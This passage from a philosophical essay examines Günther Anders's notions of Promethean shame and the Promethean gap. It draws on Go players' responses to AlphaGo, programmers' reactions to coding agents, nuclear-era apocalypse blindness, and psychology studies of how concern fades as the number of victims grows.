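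Shin and colleagues write only that the programs "may have prompted" players to leave traditional strategies and explore. Scientific American reports that the researchers checked whether the professionals had merely memorised the machine's sequences, and found that memorisation could not fully explain the better decisions and was unlikely to explain the novelty.

A natural experiment strengthens the case for causation. According to *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has changed elite play, the quality of Go decisions was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning came out in early 2017. It then rose by just over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of about two points in under two years, with younger players gaining considerably more. Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly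 while their peers did. The soldiers had presumably heard about AlphaGo, so the gains seem to have come from working with the programs rather than from knowing that machines had won.

Anders could reply that this is just human engineering again, with the Go player in place of the air force cadet. Some evidence supports this reading. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that compared the moves in 300 years of human games with the choices of a program like AlphaGo Zero. Human players' moves have matched the program's much more often since 2017, when such software became public, which suggests that players copy it. So they both explore and imitate more than they used to, and some of the novelty in their play may be new only to people.

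But the cadet takes his purpose from the aircraft, whereas a Go professional studies the program to beat other people. Like a schoolchild using a dictionary, he accepts the program as an authority on one subject, where to put the stones, without accepting any judgment about his worth as a human being.

Chess players have faced stronger machines for longer, and the game still has an enormous following. Some of their champions took defeat badly, though mostly not in the way Anders described. When Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he accused the company and its programmers of cheating. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that he kept up the charge for nearly 20 years. Kasparov refused to accept that the machine had outplayed him, whereas T. accepted machines' superiority unprompted.

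Ke Jie, the world's top Go player, came closer to T. after losing 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017. He said that computors had shown humans to be completely wrong after thousands of years of improving their tactics, and that not one human had touched "the edge of the truth of Go". He was judging the whole species harshly, and by the machine's standard. Yet he sounds more awed than ashamed, because he was talking about how deep the game had turned out to be, much as an astronomer might talk about the first pictures from a better telescope.

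Games are a mild test, however, because people play and watch Go largely for the contest between two players, and a program can win every game without taking that away. A worker whose employer wants only the product has no such protection.

### Lee Sedol's retirement

The best evidence for Anders from games is the Go player Lee Sedol. In November 2019, aged 36, he resigned from the Korea Baduk Association, which regulates professional Go in South Korea. Gizmodo reported that he told the Yonhap news agency AI had made him realise he was not at the top even if he became number one through "frantic efforts". The Jakarta Post's *Go grandmaster says computers cannot be defeated* (2019) quotes him as saying there is "an entity that cannot be defeated".

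Lee had other reasons to retire. Gizmodo reports that he was in dispute with the Korean Go association over its use of membership fees and was suing to recover his own. He had already hinted at retirement in March, after losing a special match to another human player, Ke Jie, according to Kazinform's *Go master Lee Se-dol, the only human to beat AI AlphaGo, retires*. *History of Topics 2009* (2009), a chronicle by the Nihon Ki-in, the Japanese Go association, records that Lee had also clashed with the Korean association that year over its cut of international prize money and announced his retirement then, seven years before he played AlphaGo.

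Even so, Lee was not using AI as an excuse, since he kept naming it when he no longer needed one. Kim's *Lee Sedol* reports that in June 2020 he said on a Korean television show that AlphaGo had influenced his decision. Four years later he told *The New York Times* that people used to feel awe for creativity and originality, and that much of this had vanished since AI appeared. Asia Economy's *Lee Sedol*, which summarised the interview, reports that he retired because he could no longer enjoy the game.

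In 2019 Lee's complaint was mainly that being first among humans no longer meant being the best there was. He had ranked himself against the program, which is at least the beginning of what Anders called desertion, but he did not judge himself by its standards. Asia Economy's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* describes an interview he gave to Google Korea in March 2024. He said AlphaGo had none of the "game rhythm" that Go players talk about, and he compared learning Go from AI to looking at the answer sheet. He was judging the machine by the standards of human play, whereas T. would have taken his own rhythm for a defect. Lee's closest remark to Anders, in the same interview, was that AlphaGo played so well that it created a sense of alienation.

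He did not hide either, but ended his career with a public three-game match against HanDol, a South Korean program. He won the first game with a two-stone head start, lost the second on equal terms, and lost the third in his home town of Sinan, as American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol drops to AI player in final career match* (2020) reports. He had the two-stone head start again for that last game, and his family was watching (The Korea Times, 2021).

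In March 2026 Lee went back to the hotel in Seoul where he had lost to AlphaGo and had an AI agent write a Go program, which took about 20 minutes. After a few moves he said it didn't seem like something a human could beat. Kim's *Can't stop AI in Go* quotes him as saying that competition with AI was giving way to an "era of collaboration". An AI company had organised the event, and nobody would expect a guest to confess to shame there. Anders could also say that Lee was hiding his shame by wearing his torn coat boldly. Disappointment is a simpler explanation, since Lee had given his life to becoming the best at something and the title no longer meant what he had wanted it to.

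### Programmers and coding agents

Programmers are in a harder position than Go players because people don't pay to watch them work. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code now write whole working programs from instructions in ordinary language. In February 2026 the software developer Greg Knauss published a post called "Lose Myself", which other programmers discussed widely. *Fear of AI is nothing new*, a post on the blog Writing Slowly, connects Knauss's post directly with Promethean shame.

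*Greg Knauss Is Losing Himself* (Tsai, 2026) reprints passages in which Knauss says that machines can now adequately do a job that used to belong exclusively to "skull meat", and that nothing he does, or *can* do, matters. Anders's air force instructor could have said "skull meat". But Anders defined the shame by the humiliatingly high quality of the product, and Knauss says only that machines do the job "adequately". He says he doesn't know whether the code is any good, and that nobody looks at it anyway. Something passable and cheap has made him expendable, and he thinks his industry stopped rewarding quality decades ago. That belief gives him a grievance against his trade, much like that of Marx's worker, and little reason to despise his own work.

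Knauss also had ordinary reasons to worry. Tsai sets the post beside figures showing that American technology employment had fallen by 57,000 in a year, and a report that Amazon had cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January. A guaranteed salary would perhaps have consoled him only in part. In another passage, quoted in *Greg Knauss Is Losing Himself* (Mueller, 2026), he says he went into computing because making things was fun "down at the granular level", and a salary would not bring that back. But people can grieve for a lost pleasure without being ashamed.

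Stephen Brennan, another programmer, says much the same more calmly. He accepts that the tools are getting good and uses them, but he stops having fun when he does. In *Why I Don't Have Fun With Claude Code*, Brennan (2026) explains that this is because he values the task the tool automates.

Anders called what these two men miss *voluptas laborandi*, the pleasure of working, in the same 1979 introduction where he expressed his doubts about shame. He thought that people often overlook this pleasure because work also tires them. He expected automation to take it even from those who kept their jobs, since they would become watchmen over machines. Simon Højberg's essay "The Programmer Identity Crisis", excerpted in Willison (2025), describes something close to this. Programmers who review their colleagues' AI-written code find that they have become the first layer of quality control instead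 of one of the last. Knauss, Brennan and Højberg support Anders's later idea better than they support Promethean shame.

Other programmers are delighted. In *The Giddy Nothingness of Automatic Creation*, foggyfuture describes building a prototype for about $200 in fees, with Claude Code writing 99 per cent of the software. foggyfuture reports feeling euphoric and spending an afternoon baking brownies between instructions. Willison (2026) quotes Ben Werdmuller's prediction that the industry would split between people who want the outcome and people who find their meaning in the engineering. If Werdmuller is right, a programmer's reaction depends mostly on which part of the job they loved, which is hard to reconcile with a shame that everyone is supposed to feel before superior products.

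Gus Mueller, who makes the image editor Acorn, asks "what's the point of me?" Of all these remarks, this is the closest to the question Anders gave his Prometheus, "Who am I anyway?" But Mueller is asking why anyone should bother to write an app when everybody can now have one made. He immediately answers that he has ideas and the discipline to finish things. He also says, with no sign of distress, that he has always been a middle-tier programmer.

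Obie Fernandez says that agents take over the mechanical part of coding and leave him with judgement, trade-offs and intent. In a passage that Willison (2025) reprints, he writes that typing code with his own fingers feels like a waste of his time. Like Anders's T., who hid his hands behind his back, Fernandez accepts that hands are poor tools by a machine's standard. But he is not ashamed, because he thinks his value lies in deciding what to build. A person can therefore accept the machine's standard without feeling shame, at least while he believes there is something he still does better. It is unclear whether Fernandez would stay so cheerful beside an agent with better judgement than his.

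None of this shows how common these feelings are. People who write publicly about their work are unusual, and those with strong feelings write more. If Anders is right about ashamed people, they would write the least.

### Ashamed of using the machine

Some people hide their use of AI at work. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Reif, Larrick and Soll found that people who use AI at work expect others to think them lazier and less competent, and that others do judge them this way.

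A worker who conceals his use of AI for this reason may well be ashamed, but his shame is nearly the opposite of T.'s. He is ashamed before colleagues and managers, who can actually see him. They judge him by a human standard, which values effort and doing one's own work, and they think less of him for relying on a machine. If they had all deserted to the machines' side, they would instead think less of a colleague who still did everything slowly by hand.

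Højberg complains that programmers feel too little shame. In his account, they submit code they have barely read, and when someone finds an unused function, they cheerfully say that Claude wrote it. He wants them to be embarrassed before the people who have to clean up the code.

Employers could change what their staff are embarrassed about. Tsai quotes a claim that Amazon required 80 per cent of its engineers to use its coding tool Kiro every week. Under such a rule, the engineer who writes all his code himself may be the one who keeps quiet about it. He would look much more like T., though he might be keeping quiet only out of fear of his manager.

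## The Promethean gap between producing, imagining and feeling

In the introduction to the 1956 volume, Anders defined the Promethean gap as people's increasing inability to keep up with their own products. They can always make something new, but they cannot change themselves as quickly, so they trail behind their inventions or loiter among them like bewildered dinosaurs. He joked that a person in front of a computing machine was the most classical example of surrealism, because the two belonged together so little.

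In his essay on the bomb, Anders described the gap again, in terms of size rather than speed. People can make and do more than they can imagine, and they can imagine more than they can feel. He presumed that he was only stressing another side of the same fact. But the second description is much bleaker, because people who lag behind may still catch up, while people whose capacity is too small may never do so. Anders moves between the two descriptions.

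Anders thought the gap reversed the old relation between imagination and reality, in which people took it for granted that imagination went further. In *Theses for the Atomic Age* (1960), which began as a discussion paper for students in Berlin, he called his contemporaries inverted utopians because they could not imagine what they made, whereas ordinary utopians cannot make what they imagine. This is not quite right, since physicists had to imagine the bomb before they could build it. Anders thought people lacked the ability to picture what the bomb would do to its victims.

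### Faculties of different sizes

Anders assumed that human faculties, including making, thinking, imagining and feeling, differ in how much they can handle. In a passage Dawsey quotes from the new translation, he speaks of their "holding capacities" and "effective ranges". Kant had examined the limits of reason, and Anders wanted philosophers to do the same for the other faculties. He proposed a "critique of pure feeling" to establish how much people can feel, without scolding them for feeling too little.

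The faculties also differ in elasticity. According to Anders, people can expand making and thinking as far as they like, imagination much less, and feeling hardly at all. He compared the human being to someone who works in a theatre as both set designer and actor. The designer can build almost any world, but the actor has to change himself to fit into it and soon reaches his limits.

Schraube (2005), in *Torturing Things Until They Confess*, gives a reason why our capacity to make things should exceed our capacity to feel: makers build on what others have already made. An engineer can start from the jet engine without having to invent it, but she can't build on her grandmother's remorse in the same way.

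Anders's own evidence that feeling is rigid is weaker. He observed that nobody had written a history of feelings to match the histories of deeds and ideas, and that people had therefore taken emotional life to be natural and constant. The gap may only reflect what interested historians, who have since written such histories. Anders did not fully believe that feeling is rigid, since a few pages later he argues that belief in progress had taken away people's fear of hell, which would be an enormous change in feeling.

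### The gaps on Anders's list

Anders names four gaps in the introduction. The first two are between making and imagining and between doing and feeling, and his examples of both come from bombing. The third is between knowledge and conscience. He gives no example of it there, but an example might be a shopper who knows that a factory locks in the workers who sew his shirts and still wears them without guilt. Finally, and "above all", Anders names the gap between the manufactured device and the human body, which was not made to fit the device.

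Anders pictured the gap as a straggling column of marchers, with making in front, imagination and feeling limping behind, and the body trotting at the very back in its "folkloristic rags".

Anders kept adding to the list of gaps. In the bomb essay he adds one between knowing and grasping, and another between opinions and attitudes, because people who had stopped believing in progress still faced the future as if they believed in it. By 1980, as Toscano recounts, he had also named gaps between what people can produce and what they can use, and between the most they can produce and the most they can need. Political Theology quotes his example of a computer that produces more data in a second than a thousand people could use in a thousand hours.

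Fuchs defines the gap more narrowly, as an inability to imagine the *negative* effects of technology. Anders cared most about those, but his premises apply to benefits as well. Nobody can picture the millions of people saved by the smallpox vaccine, or feel a joy that matches their number, but this harms no one. The gap is dangerous only where people need their imagination to restrain them.

### From greater power to less grasp

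Anders never numbered his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can go on expanding what they produce, without any fixed ceiling.
2. What they can imagine and feel has limits, and these limits move slowly or not at all.
3. So as their power grows, they grasp a smaller and smaller part of what they do with it.
4. To act well, people have to grasp what they are doing.
5. So the more people are able to do, the less able they are to act well.

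The first two premises are empirical, and the third step follows from them. The fourth is moral, and without it the gap would only be an interesting fact about the human mind.

The first premise is the safest, because the argument doesn't need production to be infinite. It only has to keep outgrowing the mind.

The second is less secure. Anders admitted that he did not know whether people could widen their imagination and feeling by effort. He thought that only trying would settle the question, and that the situation was hopeless if the limits turned out to be rigid. Toscano adds that people may not have to rely on imagination alone. The Soviet film-maker Dziga Vertov argued that film-makers can keep improving the camera indefinitely, though nobody can improve the human eye. Toscano suggests that techniques like Vertov's might help people see what they are jointly doing. Anders himself thought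 that aerial photographs held more truth about the present than landscape paintings did. A satellite picture of a burning forest helps someone imagine the fire, but it helps much less with grief. Technology might therefore narrow the gap between making and imagining while leaving the gap between doing and feeling almost as wide.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production. The delegates acted well on the basis of numbers, although they could hardly have pictured all the skin cancers they were preventing, let alone mourned the people who would have died of them.

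Anders could reply that few people badly wanted to keep CFCs once industry had substitutes, whereas a government that is losing a war may badly want to use its bomb. By then the laws and calculations may have failed, and one officer's horror at what he is about to do could be the only thing left to stop him. This is a good reply, but it supports only the weaker premise that grasping what one does is one of several checks on harm and matters most when the others have failed.

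### Too large to notice

Psychologists call a stimulus subliminal when it is too weak for a person to notice. Anders thought they had overlooked the opposite case, and he called an event *supraliminal* when it is too large for anyone to perceive, imagine or feel. Compact's *Günther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World* quotes his description of the bomb's significance as "historically supraliminal".

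The comparison with the senses is not exact, because a sound can be too faint to hear but not too loud to notice. A closer comparison for Anders's idea is the curvature of the earth, which people fail to see because they are standing on something so big.

In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, written in 1957, Anders put figures on the limits. He says a person can at best repent the murder of one man and perhaps imagine ten, but destroying a hundred thousand people "causes no difficulties whatsoever". He had not measured any of this, and his figures vary. In the bomb essay, he says that sharing even ten people's fear of death is too much for us.

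Still, the disproportion is real. If we can feel for only one victim, we can respond to the whole of a single murder but to only a hundred-thousandth of the bombing. A pilot who mourned each of his victims for an hour, day and night, would need more than eleven years, and he would have nothing to recall about most of them.

Anders drew a rule from this: "The more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance." He meant that people's inhibitions, fears and remorse shrink as the effects of their actions grow.

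His premises support only the weaker claim that people grasp a smaller *share* of a larger deed, not that they feel less reluctance to commit it. The pilot can still picture one man among the hundred thousand. If his feelings had merely reached their limit, the bombing should trouble him as much as one murder would, and he should be just as reluctant to carry it out. The rule holds only if he can no longer picture even that one man once the number gets large enough.

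Anders mentions two things that could have this effect. Modern killers often only "act with" many others, and they set something off whose results they never see. He treated both as secondary and insisted that the main cause was size, because mass murder lies so far outside the actions people can visualise. But a pilot differs from a man with a knife in his distance from the victims as well as in their number. To separate the two, one would have to keep the distance the same. If size alone weakened the brake, a pilot at ten thousand metres should release a bomb more readily over a large city than over a village, and that is far from obvious. (Psychologists have since run experiments on how people respond to different numbers of victims.)

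Anders was more persuasive about why people fail to notice that anything is wrong. People could hardly miss older moral conflicts, such as the one between duty and inclination, but the Promethean gap involves no such conflict. He recalled the horror of discovering, ten years earlier, that the same man could work in an extermination camp and be a good father, without the one interfering with the other. Such a man has no bad conscience to overcome, because his work never engages the feelings that would make him object.

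### The planner and the pilot

A person can predict an effect correctly and still not grasp it in Anders's sense. Suppose a military planner calculates that a bomb would kill 140,000 people in a city. A colleague finds a mistake in his population figures and corrects the estimate to 170,000. The planner thanks him, types in the new number and goes to lunch. The new estimate may be excellent, and the planner knows the effects of nuclear weapons thoroughly, but the additional 30,000 deaths have not changed what he imagines or feels.

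Anders would say that the planner "only" knows. He placed such knowledge nearer to ignorance than to understanding, and suspected that people sometimes cry "I know, I know!" so that nobody will tell them any more. He also thought that the commander-in-chief grasps no more than the infantryman, and the president no more than the miner, so incompetent people have the power to end the world.

That last step goes too far. A president who knows where the missiles are aimed is better placed to prevent a war than a miner, whatever either of them can feel. Anders was right that expertise doesn't increase an expert's capacity to feel, but competence also includes knowing what will happen and how to stop it.

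Anders never said precisely what grasping a mass killing would involve. If it required grieving separately for every victim, nobody would ever have grasped a plague or a large earthquake either, and the only modern part of the failure would be that people now cause deaths on that scale themselves. A weaker requirement is that 30,000 extra deaths should make *some* difference to how the planner feels or what he does next. The planner fails even that requirement, but other people might meet it.

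Anders found a real case in the American newspapers. A bomber pilot had helped to lay waste to towns and whole countries during the war, as one of many and without thinking anything of it. Afterwards he tried to trace everything he had done, failed, and fled into a monastery. A year later, when he was still there, the papers printed his remark "I still don't get it." Anders saw this as the classic testimony of a man trying in vain to catch up with himself.

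The testimony is moving, but it also counts against the idea that people who cannot grasp a deed cannot respond to it, because this man gave up his ordinary life over something he still did not grasp.

### Marx, Ogburn and Collingridge

Anders knew that Marxists had described something similar. Marx distinguished a society's economic base from its superstructure of law, politics and ideas, and Marxists noticed that the superstructure often changes more slowly. Anders accepted that this was a gap, but considered it only one of many. Marx expected revolution to resolve the mismatch between these parts of society. The Promethean gap, by contrast, exists within every individual, whether owner or worker, and a revolution would not by itself enlarge anyone's imagination. Marxists object that locating the gap in everyone hides who profits from the machines.

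The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in 1922. He argued that material culture, such as tools and machines, tends to change first, and laws and customs take time to adjust. Factory machinery, for example, had been maiming American workers for decades before most states passed compensation laws in the 1910s. A legislature can close such a lag by passing a good law, even if none of its members can imagine losing a hand. Governments could likewise abolish nuclear weapons by treaty even if no negotiator could picture a nuclear war, which would end the cultural lag but leave the Promethean gap as wide as before.

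The word "lag" also tends to suggest that the slower side should catch up. Anders refused to judge everything else by the speed of production. He thought products might well be changing too fast and requiring people to do something they could not.

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology. While a technology is new, people could easily change it but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. As an example of how hard such harm is to foresee, he mentioned an early British royal commission on the motor car that worried most about dust from untarred roads. Collingridge's dilemma concerns information and control, so somebody with perfect foresight and the ability to switch the technology off would escape it, but might still not grasp the harm they foresaw.

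Anders did share Collingridge's worry about what happens later. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* he argues that destroying every bomb would not end the danger, because people would still know how to make one and would have to keep resolving, for ever, never to use it. This goes beyond anything in Collingridge, since a society cannot choose to forget physics the way it can choose, at great expense, to tear up its roads.

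Plain ignorance is the easiest to tell apart from the gap, because information removes it. The chemists who first put CFCs into refrigerators did not know that these would harm the ozone layer, which researchers discovered later. The planner already has all the facts, so more information would not close the gap.

### Slope, lag or discrepancy

The English translations of *Gefälle* emphasize different parts of the idea. "Lag" emphasizes the difference in speed and suggests that patience might help. "Discrepancy", which Schraube uses, could describe an accounting error. "Gap" is the plainest, but it suggests two sides with nothing between them, which makes people think of bridging it. "Gradient", in the new translation, keeps the slope of the German word and allows for several levels, from making down through imagining to feeling. It also sounds rather technical, and Public Discourse has to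 explain it as a disproportion between human faculties. The English text of the *Commandments* uses both "gap" and "incline" within a few pages, so there is little point in insisting on one word.

Some of the German is harder to translate. Political Theology Network describes the central contrast as between *Herstellung* (production) and *Vorstellung* (imagination), both from the verb *stellen*, "to put". *Wissen* (knowledge) and *Gewissen* (conscience) are also nearly the same word. The similarity within each pair makes it easy to assume in German that all the gaps are related.

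### One gap or several

Anders believed that the gaps between producing, imagining and feeling all followed the same pattern. He wrote that it hardly mattered which pair one examined, since one side was always ahead and the other always lagged behind. But gaps with the same pattern can have different causes, and asking what would help in each case is a useful way to check.

The gaps between making and imagining, doing and feeling, and knowing and grasping do seem to be of the same kind. A week in a Hiroshima hospital in 1945 might have narrowed all three for the planner. It is less clear that the gap between knowledge and conscience belongs with them. The shopper may be able to picture the locked factory in detail and still buy the shirt because it is cheap. Such a shopper has enough imagination but lacks the will to act on it.

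The gap between the body and machines is different because imagination can't close it. No effort of imagination will stop an air force cadet from fainting in a centrifuge, though engineers may be able to build an aircraft that puts less strain on him. This gap really belongs with the shame essay, and Anders admitted that he chose the word "Promethean" partly to tie the two essays together.

The gap between production and need fits worst of all. If a bakery bakes more bread than the town can eat, nothing is wrong with the townspeople's appetite, and nobody should ask them to increase it.

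Schraube distinguishes two sources even for the three gaps that belong together. One is the limited capacity of imagination and feeling, and the other is the division of labour. The division of labour affects a man who fits valves without knowing that they are for missiles. The limits of imagination and feeling affect the engineer who designed the missile and knows exactly what it is for. One walk through the assembly hall might help the fitter grasp a good deal more, but it is unlikely to help the engineer, who already walks through it every morning.

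## Apocalypse blindness and the experiments on mass death

By the time Anders published his essay on the bomb in 1956, the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs. Anybody who read a newspaper knew this, but most readers carried on as usual. Anders called their condition apocalypse blindness. They knew that humanity might come to an end, but they could neither grasp nor fear it.

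In *Reflections on the H Bomb*, a shortened English version of that essay, Anders argued that people were far too little afraid. Fear that matched the danger would paralyse them or keep them in constant alarm. He thought his contemporaries were unable to be afraid, although they liked to say that they lived in an age of anxiety.

Anders also described what happens when people try to be afraid. Usually they feel nothing. Sometimes dread overwhelms them, but according to Anders they are stunned by finding that they cannot respond to the danger, rather than by the danger itself. They then go back to their everyday feelings, embarrassed, irritated or even relieved.

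Anders called people's inability to produce the right feeling about the bomb the freezing point of human freedom. He considered this less free than the condition of a Stoic who could not act but could still think and feel as he pleased, or of later people who could feel only what they were supposed to feel but at least managed that. This ranking is hard to accept, because someone who feels too little fear can still vote and march, which the Stoic could not do.

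It's also unclear how much fear would be enough. Fear only has to be strong enough to make people act, however large the danger, and fear that matched the end of the world would leave nobody fit to prevent it. Anders's claim is easier to defend if he means only that people fear too little to do anything.

### What there is to be afraid of

Anders divided history into three chapters and summed up each in a sentence. The first sentence is the old textbook example "All men are mortal". It became "All men are exterminable" with the extermination camps, and "Mankind as a whole is exterminable" with the bomb.

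The last sentence changes what it means for one person to die. People used to die within a human world that went on without them, and some hoped to be remembered in it. Anders compared the famous to passengers with a great reputation on a ship that nobody on land has heard of. If humanity dies out, the ship sinks. He thought the past would then die a second time, because nobody would be left to tell what had been from what had never been.

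Taken literally, this is wrong. If two people loved each other in Breslau in 1910, it will always be true that they did, whether or not anyone remembers. But people do care about leaving something behind, and Anders was right that extinction would take that legacy away from everyone at once, including the dead.

Anders also concluded that the atomic age must be the last one, since people cannot unlearn how to build the bomb. *Apocalypse-Blindness and Insight* (Brewer, 2026) argues that this in effect contradicts his own discovery that a single invention can change the basic conditions of human history. If one event in 1945 could change them, it is hard to see why a later one could not.

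### Why people do not fear it

Anders's first explanation is the Promethean gap itself. Fear is a feeling, feelings have a limited capacity, and the end of humanity exceeds it.

A limited capacity for fear can explain why people find it hard to fear nuclear war, but not why that fear comes and goes. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York against nuclear weapons. Ten years later the movement had shrunk to a fraction of its size, although the United States and Russia still had thousands of warheads. The human capacity for fear can hardly have changed that much in a decade. Politics and the news must account for much of the difference, and perhaps people also get used to a danger when the disaster doesn't happen.

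The second cause is belief in progress. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, published by e-flux, Anders explains that earlier believers expected the end of the world to bring the kingdom of God. Believers in progress still expected a better world, but without a catastrophe first, because they thought history would keep improving without end. The bomb threatens an end with nothing after it, which hardly anyone had considered except natural philosophers who speculated about the heat death of the universe. Anders thought faith in progress had become second nature, so people could not fit such an end into their picture of history.

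Losing this faith does not necessarily help. According to Compact, Anders saw nihilism as its mirror image. The nihilist thinks humanity has no point anyway, so the bomb may as well stay. Both he and the optimist assume that nothing depends on what they do.

Mackowitz (2017) finds in Anders's unpublished papers an early critique of the concept of progress that did not rest only on the Holocaust and the atomic bomb. This suggests that Anders was not simply reacting to the shock of 1945, but also that he was already inclined to blame progress before then. His claim is also difficult to test, because he said that people who no longer believed in progress still faced the future as if they did, which leaves no group to compare with the believers.

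The third cause is "mediality," Anders's word for work in which people take part in something without seeing its purpose. Ursitti (2022) explains in *From Genus Mortalium to Mortal Genus* that the worker is responsible for how efficiently she makes the product but not for its purpose. She may not even know what the product is.

The first atomic bomb is the clearest example of Anders's view that divided work keeps people from being alarmed. Tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee during the war, many of them watching dials and turning knobs. Most learned only in August 1945 that they had been enriching uranium, so they could not have feared the bomb while they worked on it. A group of physicists in Chicago who did know about the bomb urged the government in June 1945 not to use it on Japan without warning. But Edward Teller, who also understood the whole project, went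 on to campaign for the hydrogen bomb.

Anders thought workers kept this habit outside work. Someone who spends forty hours a week not asking what his work is for is unlikely to start asking in his free time where history is going. Dawsey quotes him calling the workplace "the birthplace of the conformist", whereas many Marxists expected the factory to teach solidarity. Anders described what happened there as *Gleichschaltung*, the Nazis' term for bringing institutions into line.

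The division of labour also leads people to assume that every problem belongs to some department, and that the bomb belongs to politicians and generals. At first they feel they aren't allowed to interfere, and soon they are relieved to feel they don't need to. That relief is sensible when someone competent is in charge, as when a gas company deals with a reported leak, but Anders believed that nobody was competent to deal with the end of the world.

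### How feeling could fail as numbers rise

Each of these causes may work without the others, but the gap is the one psychologists have come closest to testing. They have mostly asked how people's concern changes with the number of victims. The three main possibilities are that concern keeps growing but more and more slowly, that it levels off, or that it falls, so that people care less about many victims than about one.

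Psychologists often describe the relation with a power function:

v(N) = N^b

Here N is the number of victims, v(N) is the weight a person gives to their deaths, and b sets how fast that weight grows as N increases. One death always has a weight of 1.

| b | What happens as N rises | Weight of 2 deaths | Weight of 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every death counts equally | 2 | 100,000 |
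| 0.3 | Concern grows ever more slowly | 1.23 | about 32 |
| 0 | Concern is level from the first death | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | Concern falls | 0.5 | 0.00001 |

At a value of 0.3, which is only an illustration, 100,000 deaths weigh about 32 times as much as one, so each victim counts for roughly a 3,200th of what a lone victim would. For the military planner who corrected his estimate from 140,000 deaths to 170,000, the extra 30,000 would add about 6 per cent to the weight, which he might well not notice.

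Anders wavered between these possibilities. When he wrote that emotions have a limited capacity, he implied that they level off. But he also said that people have scruples about murdering one man, fewer about shooting a hundred, and none at all about bombing a city, so that the heart's performance stands "in inverse ratio" to the size of the deed. A mathematical inverse ratio is the last row of the table, where doubling the victims halves the scruples. Anders did mean that feeling falls as the number of victims rises, though surely not in that exact proportion.

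It matters which of these is true, because Anders's rule that larger deeds meet smaller hindrances holds only if concern falls.

### Birds, pandas and refugees

The most famous result about large numbers comes from the early 1990s, when William Desvousges and colleagues told people about migratory birds drowning in uncovered ponds of waste oil and asked how much they would pay to cover the ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Economists call this scope insensitivity. In the power function, b is about 0.02, so the curve is almost flat.

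One reason for caution is that Exxon, which faced claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, had paid for the research and had an interest in showing that surveys could not put a price on dead wildlife. Respondents also read that even 200,000 birds were only about 2 per cent of the population, so they may have judged all three losses to be small. Each person saw only one number, and someone who had seen all three might well have offered more for the largest.

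*Morality in the anthropocene*, a later paper, reports that people give roughly the same amount to help anywhere from 2,000 to 200,000 "victims". This probably refers to the bird study, but a reader could easily take the victims for human beings.

There is also evidence that people judge lives saved as a share of the lives at risk. *Numbing or sensitization?*, by Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, summarises a 1997 study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, which found that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues called this "psychophysical numbing", but it may have little to do with numbness. Rescuing the same number of people sounds like a success when they are almost half of a refugee camp and like a failure when they are less than a fiftieth of a larger one.

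Hsee and Rottenstreich's study of donations for pandas came closer to separating feeling from calculation. When people saw photographs, their donations for one panda and for four did not differ significantly, but when they saw plain dots instead, they offered more for four. The photographs seem to have made people respond to the sight of a panda, while the dots let them count. Anders would probably have welcomed this result, since the people who felt more responded less to the number.

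### Fading from the second child

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll think that concern sometimes falls as the number of people in need rises. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) tested whether the fall could begin with the second person.

In one experiment, 208 Swedish students saw a description and photograph of a starving seven-year-old girl called Rokia, a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or both. The students said how much they would hypothetically give, up to 70 crowns. They offered 37.7 crowns on average for one child and 26.3 for two. They also rated their feelings about donating slightly lower for two children (3.3 out of 5) than for one (3.7).

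With real money the difference was much smaller. Another 168 students each earned 70 crowns for filling in a survey and could put some of it in an envelope for Save the Children. They gave 24.5 crowns for one child and 21.5 for two. Västfjäll and colleagues count this difference as significant, but only because they used a one-sided test, which looked only for a fall. It would not have passed the significance threshold in the usual two-sided test.

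In a further experiment, the researchers attached sensors to the faces of 107 students to record activity in the muscle that pulls the cheek back in a smile. Donations fell from 24.9 crowns for one child to 23.4 for two, and were lower still for eight. The muscle was also less active for larger groups of children.

These experiments are far from Anders's subject. The researchers recorded *pleasant* feelings about helping living children, and we can learn little about remorse from a muscle used in smiling. Someone may feel less of a warm glow when there are eight children because he knows he can't help them all, yet be just as sad for them, or sadder. We also can't infer much about 100,000 people from a small drop in feeling between one child and two.

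Västfjäll and colleagues also found that the fading reversed when they described several children as a single unit. This counts against the view that large numbers alone exhaust our feelings. People may find it easier to care about a family of eight than about eight strangers.

Another explanation is that people deliberately limit their feelings. In experiments that Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne published in 2011, people who expected to be asked for a donation felt less compassion for eight children than for one. People who didn't expect to be asked showed no such drop. Compassion for eight children can cost a person a lot of money, which gives him a reason not to let himself feel too much.

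If this is right, the fading is closer to looking away than to blindness. Anders described a faculty that is too small, and we can hardly blame people for that. But a person who protects himself from a burdensome feeling is capable of having it. The two explanations also call for different remedies, because exercises in imagination would do little for someone who imagines the victims well enough and would rather stop.

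### One child and a statistic

People often say that a single identifiable victim moves us more than a statistic. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 for an unrelated task and then invited them to give some of it to charity. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry girl, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43.

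Small and colleagues also tried to correct the difference by teaching people about it, but the lesson reduced giving overall, because people gave less to Rokia and no more to the millions. This seemed to count against Anders's hope that people could learn to feel on the scale of their deeds, since they learned only to feel less for the one person they could picture.

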